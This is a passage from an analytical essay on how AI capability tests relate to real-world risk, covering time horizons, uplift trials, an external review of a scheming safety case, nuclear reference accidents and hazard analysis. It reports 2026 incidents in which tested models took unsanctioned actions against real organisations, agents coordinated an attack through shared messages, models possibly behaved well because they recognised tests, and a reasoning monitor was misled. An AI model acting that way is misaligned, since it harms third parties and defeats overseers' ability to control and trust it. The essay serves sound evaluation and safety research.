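A capability level can also be valid for one kind of work and badly wrong for another. According to a METR note on the limits of time horizons, the original measurements came mostly from software and research tasks. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model has to interpret what is on a screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

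At that ratio, a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have one of only about two and a half to six minutes on tasks that involve using a graphical interface. The online shop's agent might be able to rewrite the refund program but fail to navigate a courier's website. The author also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

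Growth in horizons seems to carry over better than their level does. The UK AI Security Institute cites METR's research as evidence that horizons are getting longer in many fields, including visual computer use. This helps someone forecasting progress, but a company deciding whether to hand a job to an AI now needs to know the horizon for that job.

Even within software, task length may not predict success. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need, so models ought to fail more often on expensive jobs. According to the METR author, OpenAI found no correlation between price and success, and he still does not know why. Prices may be a poor guide to hours. But if they are a good guide, the steady fall in success on longer tasks may partly reflect which tasks METR chose, and evaluators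 could not use METR's results to estimate a model's capability level on freelance work.

The author gives further reasons why models may do worse in real jobs than in tests. Many test tasks are clearly defined and require no knowledge of an existing project, and a program can score them. AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overstating real ability, an evaluator would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which is difficult. Most jobs that take a person months also involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

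A model's time horizon therefore does not translate directly into labour saved. A model with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but its remaining failures would probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

### When a test understates ability

Other evidence points the opposite way. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of an agent for cyber tasks without changing the model, and the agent's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic version needed, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts. A larger budget can raise the success rate further, as it did in the simulated attack with 32 steps.

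The institute used SWE-bench, a set of software problems, to compare models in a minimal set-up with the best agents that outside developers had built. Better agent software helped most in late 2024, when it increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has narrowed since then, but the institute cannot tell whether this is because newer models need less help, the benchmark has become too easy, or developers have not yet built the best software for these models.

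These gains could help evaluators decide how large a safety margin should be. A margin of ten percentage points would just have covered the institute's improvement on cyber tasks, but not the 66 points that GPT-4 Turbo gained on memory flaws. If evaluators recorded each model's first published result and the best result anyone later obtained from it, they could base the margin on the largest past gains. They would need a separate record for each field, and a new training method could still produce a larger gain than any recorded.

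Tests with people can understate a model's ability too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so many of the novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although judging cell health depends partly on how the cells look. All the participants with AI had received only four hours of training in using it.

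Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Users with more practice, later models or software for specific biological tasks might have gained more. On the other hand, the trial supplied equipment and materials that someone working in secret would have to obtain.

### Measuring the link

Researchers could measure how well reference tasks predict results on real ones instead of arguing case by case. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes placing tasks in a common space and describes each task by 18 numbers, including how much expertise it requires, how much chemistry it involves and how easily someone could detect it. A formula turns the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score.

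Researchers would then measure uplift, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, on many pairs of proxy and target tasks. They would check whether uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target, and how similar the tasks must be for the prediction to be good enough to use.

The paper presents this as an example for others to refine, and several parts need work. The main text requires an R² above 0.25, but the appendix requires only a correlation of at least 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. The similarity formula also depends on the scale of the weights given to the 18 numbers, so doubling every weight would halve the score.

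In the worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but the values behind that figure are illustrative. With the same values, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance, so anyone using the method would first have to replace these values with real data. The target task in the example is also a written plan for acquiring biological materials. A proxy could predict the quality of such plans very well and still not predict success in a laboratory, where the evidence from biology shows the largest gap.

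Each pair of tasks also gives only one uplift figure for the proxy and one for the target, and researchers cannot calculate a correlation from a single point. To validate a particular proxy, they need many results on the same two tasks, from different models or people.

Researchers could randomly assign novices to work with or without AI, then have each person solve written laboratory problems and carry out a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. The written test would be a poor proxy for individual ability if high scorers were no more successful in the laboratory. It would be a poor proxy for uplift if AI raised written scores but not laboratory results, even if the test predicted which people would do best in the laboratory. Comparing the virology test with the laboratory trial cannot separate these possibilities, because different people took part in each.

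The written test might also teach people something useful for the laboratory, so half of the participants should do the laboratory work first. Rare success is a harder problem, because at a completion rate of 6%, researchers would need more than 800 people to see 50 completions. Recording how many steps each person finishes, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information from a smaller group.

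### A result that would settle the question for novice laboratory work

An inability argument needs evidence that a model below the pass mark cannot help too much, not an accurate prediction of how much AI helps. A large trial could provide this evidence for novices doing one laboratory procedure. Before starting, researchers would fix the written test, the pass mark and the largest acceptable increase in laboratory success. They would then compare people without AI, people using a model just below the pass mark, and people using a model well above it.

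Suppose the largest acceptable increase in the success rate is a doubling. If the weaker model clearly more than doubled the rate, the inability argument would fail for that test and pass mark. If the upper end of the interval for the weaker model's increase were below a doubling, the argument would hold for those users and that procedure. The group with the stronger model would show whether the trial could detect help from AI. If neither model made a difference, both would look safe for novices to use, but nobody would know whether the pass mark was set correctly.

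Such a trial would have to be much larger than the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, which had about 77 people in each group. If 6.6% of people complete the work without AI and the weaker model makes no difference, each group needs about 500 people to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate with 95% confidence. If a longer trial let 20% of people finish without AI, about 140 in each group would be enough.

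## Whether serious harm falls outside the reference case

Even a perfect link between test results and real results would hold only for the conditions that evaluators tested. Sceptics argue that the worst events start under other conditions, such as when someone leaves a permission open, sets a job that has no legitimate solution, or runs a thousand copies of a model side by side. None of these is a harder version of a task in the test, so choosing a better task or a higher percentile wouldn't cover them.

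If the online shop raises its reference level from the 99th percentile of refund requests to the 99.99th, it will test stranger refunds, but still with the agent's usual permissions. It will not learn what the agent does when a technician mistakenly gives it control of the whole customer database. A large enough sample of requests would eventually include the rare kinds, but it would not include the technician's mistake, which changes the agent's permissions rather than the request.

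Testing also increases the share of the remaining risk that lies outside the tests, because developers fix the failures they find. Suppose the tests cover 90% of the risk and the fixes remove 99% of that part. Then 10.9% of the original risk remains, and about 92% of that comes from conditions the tests didn't cover.

### A safety case that depended on stealth

The most detailed version of this criticism is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case makes an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also had at least basic situational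 awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and how people are supervising it. Google DeepMind used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

The high bar for stealth came from a comparison with employees. The argument was that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no worked threat model, case study or data supporting this premise, and looked for counterexamples.

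In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed, without anyone at either company having to hide anything.

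Of the two incidents, only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own standard for severe harm. Google DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. The reviewers put losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That figure is an estimate, since according to the headline of the article they cite, the outage "could" cost the UK economy up to £2.3 billion. Even counting only UK losses, the outage would fall below the $1 billion threshold only if the estimate were about double the true amount.

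Both events were also accidents, while the safety case was about misaligned systems. Companies make so many software changes that a few honest mistakes get through review. A model trying to do damage would have to choose a change that was destructive but likely to pass review, and if a reviewer recognised one attempt as sabotage, the company would probably check everything else the model had written. Two accidents therefore don't show that a deliberate attempt would be likely to work.

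But the premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and a single real case refutes that. A model could also try more often than any employee, and even a tiny chance of success per attempt adds up over thousands of attempts, as long as the failures look like ordinary bugs. Google DeepMind had itself listed speed and the number of opportunities as reasons a model might need less stealth than a person.

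How much the accidents matter depends on which claim the safety case makes. The claim in its diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, and under that wording a faulty update is a clear way for it to cause harm. The claim in the text is mostly limited to harm through scheming, and the accidents are much weaker evidence against that narrower claim.

The reviewers' own list of routes to harm is more relevant to AI. In one route, an engineer lets a coding agent change settings on live systems. The change passes the automatic checks and a colleague approves it, but a normal rise in traffic later causes a chain of failures that cuts off payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help but were not necessary. They called the scenario moderately plausible without extra protection, based on group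 discussion; they did not measure it.

They also objected that Google DeepMind had tested the model alone. They describe a deployed system as having 11 parts, including the model, its tools, its memory, the monitoring and the people who approve its work. Stored notes and instructions can give a model information about its surroundings that it failed to work out in a test. The surrounding system can also link steps that look harmless individually. Either would let a less capable model cause harm.

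The review has its own limits. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, so they may have held it to a standard it was not written to meet. They still thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in deployment.

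### Reference accidents in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have worked with this problem for decades. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the first safety cases in 1965. Reactor designers choose a set of reference accidents, called design-basis accidents. A standard example is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The plant's safety systems must bring each one under control, even under pessimistic assumptions.

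Engineers use the reference accident to decide how strong the safety systems must be. More severe accidents are still possible, so they analyse these separately, often with more realistic assumptions, and plan a second set of measures to limit the damage.

The reference tsunami for the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was much too low. The original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident. The operator, TEPCO, later raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached around 15 metres and flooded the main buildings, which stood about 10 metres above sea level. It knocked out most of the backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

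This only partly supports the sceptics. A 15-metre tsunami is a bigger version of the event the designers had planned for, so a higher reference level would have covered it. Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO modelled a large earthquake off the Fukushima coast and calculated a tsunami height of around 15 metres. The company and its regulator wanted further study, and the plant was still unprepared when the wave came. The reference case failed because nobody acted on the evidence against it, which is a different problem from failing to imagine a condition.

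Afterwards, regulators did more than raise the height. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for external events beyond their design basis, with portable equipment and outside help to keep the fuel cool if the installed systems failed. In 2013 Japan's new regulator made previously voluntary measures against severe accidents compulsory. These measures help whatever causes a power cut, including causes no one has listed.

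An AI developer could copy this arrangement by setting a capability threshold and preparing in case it is wrong. Choosing the reference level would be harder, because engineers can measure tsunamis in metres and look for traces of old ones, but there is no such scale for a mistaken permission.

### Rare overall, common under one condition

Several incidents in 2026 showed AI models behaving badly under conditions that evaluators had not planned to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed one in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July, AISI gave seven models a simulated network to attack and let them use the live internet, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions outside the exercise that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm.

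| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate was 8% across all runs and 21% for Mythos 5. Some runs had faulty instructions that put the part of the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. The institute counted these ten runs separately from the ten in the table. The faulty instructions cannot fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because in some runs they did so even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

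Standard tests had given little warning. In pre-release tests of behaviour, Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8, though still sometimes reckless in pursuing a user's goals.

The contrast is sharper in Anthropic's (2026) investigation of its own incidents, which describes four cases in which its models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. When it recreated one of the conditions, an exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

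The search that found four cases in 481 million transcripts covered many kinds of work and several models, and most of the transcripts gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The total is therefore not the model's rate of misbehaviour. It is reassuring about past use but is little help in predicting what would happen after the next configuration error. The 80% figure is also limited because it comes from a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far such results apply to the real world.

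Unlike difficult customers, configuration errors also don't occur at random. If an engineer copies a faulty template into 1,000 runs, all 1,000 have the fault. If 80% of those runs led to a harmful action, that would be about 800 harmful actions from a condition that had never occurred before.

In the largest incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how this happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

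The share of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents one counts. It was at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, about 58% of those that found the shared messages, and over 90% of the 533 active there during the attack. The agents that found the messages were often already looking for a way to cheat on their tasks, so the last figure doesn't mean that nine in ten agents picked at random would have joined. An evaluator who tested each agent alone would not have seen the condition that mattered, which was access to the shared messages.

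All these incidents happened during security tests of models with weaker safeguards than the public versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. None of the incidents is known to have caused harm near $1 billion. They are good evidence that dangerous behaviour can fall outside the reference case, but much weaker evidence that the most severe harm does. Testing is also a use of the model, though, and these tests reached real people and companies before anyone had checked whether the models were safe to use in that way.

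### When failures influence each other

The incidents also violate the assumption of independent trials behind the usual calculations, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n and the rule of three. In the OpenAI incident, agents joined because other agents were already taking part. In the UK institute's tests, one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

To see why this matters, compare two groups of 1,000 agents. In each group, every agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing.

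| | Agents fail independently | All fail together or none do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about one in 9 million | one in 1,000 |

The average is the same, but the second group is far more likely both to produce a disaster and to pass a test without failures, so a clean result from it is weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 independent agents all behave well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the agents always fail together, the evaluator has effectively run one trial, and the bound is 95%.

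Even a weak correlation between agents removes most of the evidence that a large group would otherwise provide. Under the correction for groups of similar prompts, one group of 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1 counts as only about ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. To get independent evidence about groups, an evaluator has to test many separate groups that can fail independently.

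Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several safeguards at once. Two backup generators that each fail once in 100 emergencies would both fail once in 10,000 if the failures were independent. But if the same flood can reach both, they fail together whenever it comes. Copies of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so a message that persuades one copy may well persuade the others.

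Groups of agents can also do things that a single agent cannot. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the OpenAI agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to get information for the rest. An inability argument based on one agent's failures would therefore have understated what the group could do.

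The investigators had six days at OpenAI and access to over 1,000 full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of reference cases can point out that many severe harms still require ability. One bad update can crash millions of computers, but a biological weapon can't be built by accident. Even the review of Google DeepMind's safety case lists abilities that its scenarios require, such as writing code or finding security flaws. A model without these abilities could not cause the harm by those routes, however careless its operators were.

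By this argument, Google DeepMind chose the wrong ability, but the method itself is still sound. But developers train and sell their models to write code, so they can no longer use an inability argument for any harm that requires little more than coding.

A second answer is that each incident can become part of the next reference case. Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of comparable runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on tests of the faults that the incidents had revealed, such as recklessness and biased reasoning about evidence, so evaluators could measure the weakness once they knew what to look for.

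In October 2026 Anthropic and the UK institute each published a further analysis of the July incident, and both found that newer models behaved much better. It isn't clear that these models are safer. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but according to XenoSpectrum, the institute could not rule out that the models were careful because they had recognised a test. If that is why they were careful, adding a known incident to the tests could improve the scores without making the next real incident less likely.

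Hazard analysis can find some dangerous conditions before they cause an incident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk industries, as a complement to capability thresholds and tests. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process and ask how each control action could become unsafe.

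For the online shop, one control action is paying a refund. The analysts would ask what happens if the agent doesn't pay when it should, pays when it shouldn't, pays too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long. They would then look for causes. The agent might pay too early because the courier's system marks parcels as returned before anyone has opened them. It might pay when it shouldn't because a technician gave it extra permissions for one evening and forgot to withdraw them. The analysts could find both causes even if neither appeared in the shop's records of past refunds.

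Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers applied the method part-time for five months. They found defects and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but they made that judgement in hindsight. The method also lists causes without giving their probabilities, so it cannot show on its own that a risk is below a limit. It can also miss a connection that the analysts left off their map.

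Feakins and colleagues want this search to continue from a system's first design decisions until its retirement. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the hazards at every stage, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. Safety cases for AI have mostly relied on evidence gathered after a model is finished, when developers have fewer ways to remove a hazard they discover.

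Monitoring can catch what both tests and hazard analysis miss. The UK institute's security team noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July through general security monitoring, since the evaluation had no monitoring of its own. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The institute is now adding monitors that can block such actions as they happen.

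Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because that reasoning led them to classify it as a case where nothing real was at stake. A monitor adds less protection than it seems to if the same misleading text can get past both the monitor and the model's own caution.

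### What evidence would decide

Investigators could settle much of this by asking of every serious incident whether the developer had tested the condition that led to it and, if not, whether a harder task or a higher percentile would have revealed the problem. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to establish the conditions of an incident, the safeguards that were active, the root cause, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. If most serious incidents came from untested conditions, the sceptics would be right about where the risk lies. If existing tests had flagged the problem in every one of 20 unrelated incidents, investigators could be 95% confident that less than about 14% of serious incidents come from untested conditions.

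However, incident records are biased towards the sceptics' view. When a test reveals a dangerous ability and the developer adds safeguards that prevent the harm, there is no incident to record. To correct for this, investigators would also have to count the problems that tests caught before release and estimate how much harm each could have done.

An experiment would avoid this bias by having one team design the reference tasks while a second, working separately, used hazard analysis to write a hidden set of unusual conditions, such as excessive permissions, impossible tasks and groups of agents that can communicate. Evaluators would test many models on both sets in a secure environment. If results on the reference tasks predicted which models failed under the hidden conditions, and how badly, a good reference case would provide evidence about conditions beyond its own. If models with similar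 reference results behaved very differently under the hidden conditions, better reference tasks of the same kind would not solve the problem.

The experiment would have to use conditions that the models could not recognise as tests, and evaluators cannot yet reliably check this. It would also be limited to conditions that the second team had thought of. To find out how many the team had missed, the researchers would have to keep the list of conditions and compare it with the causes of later incidents.
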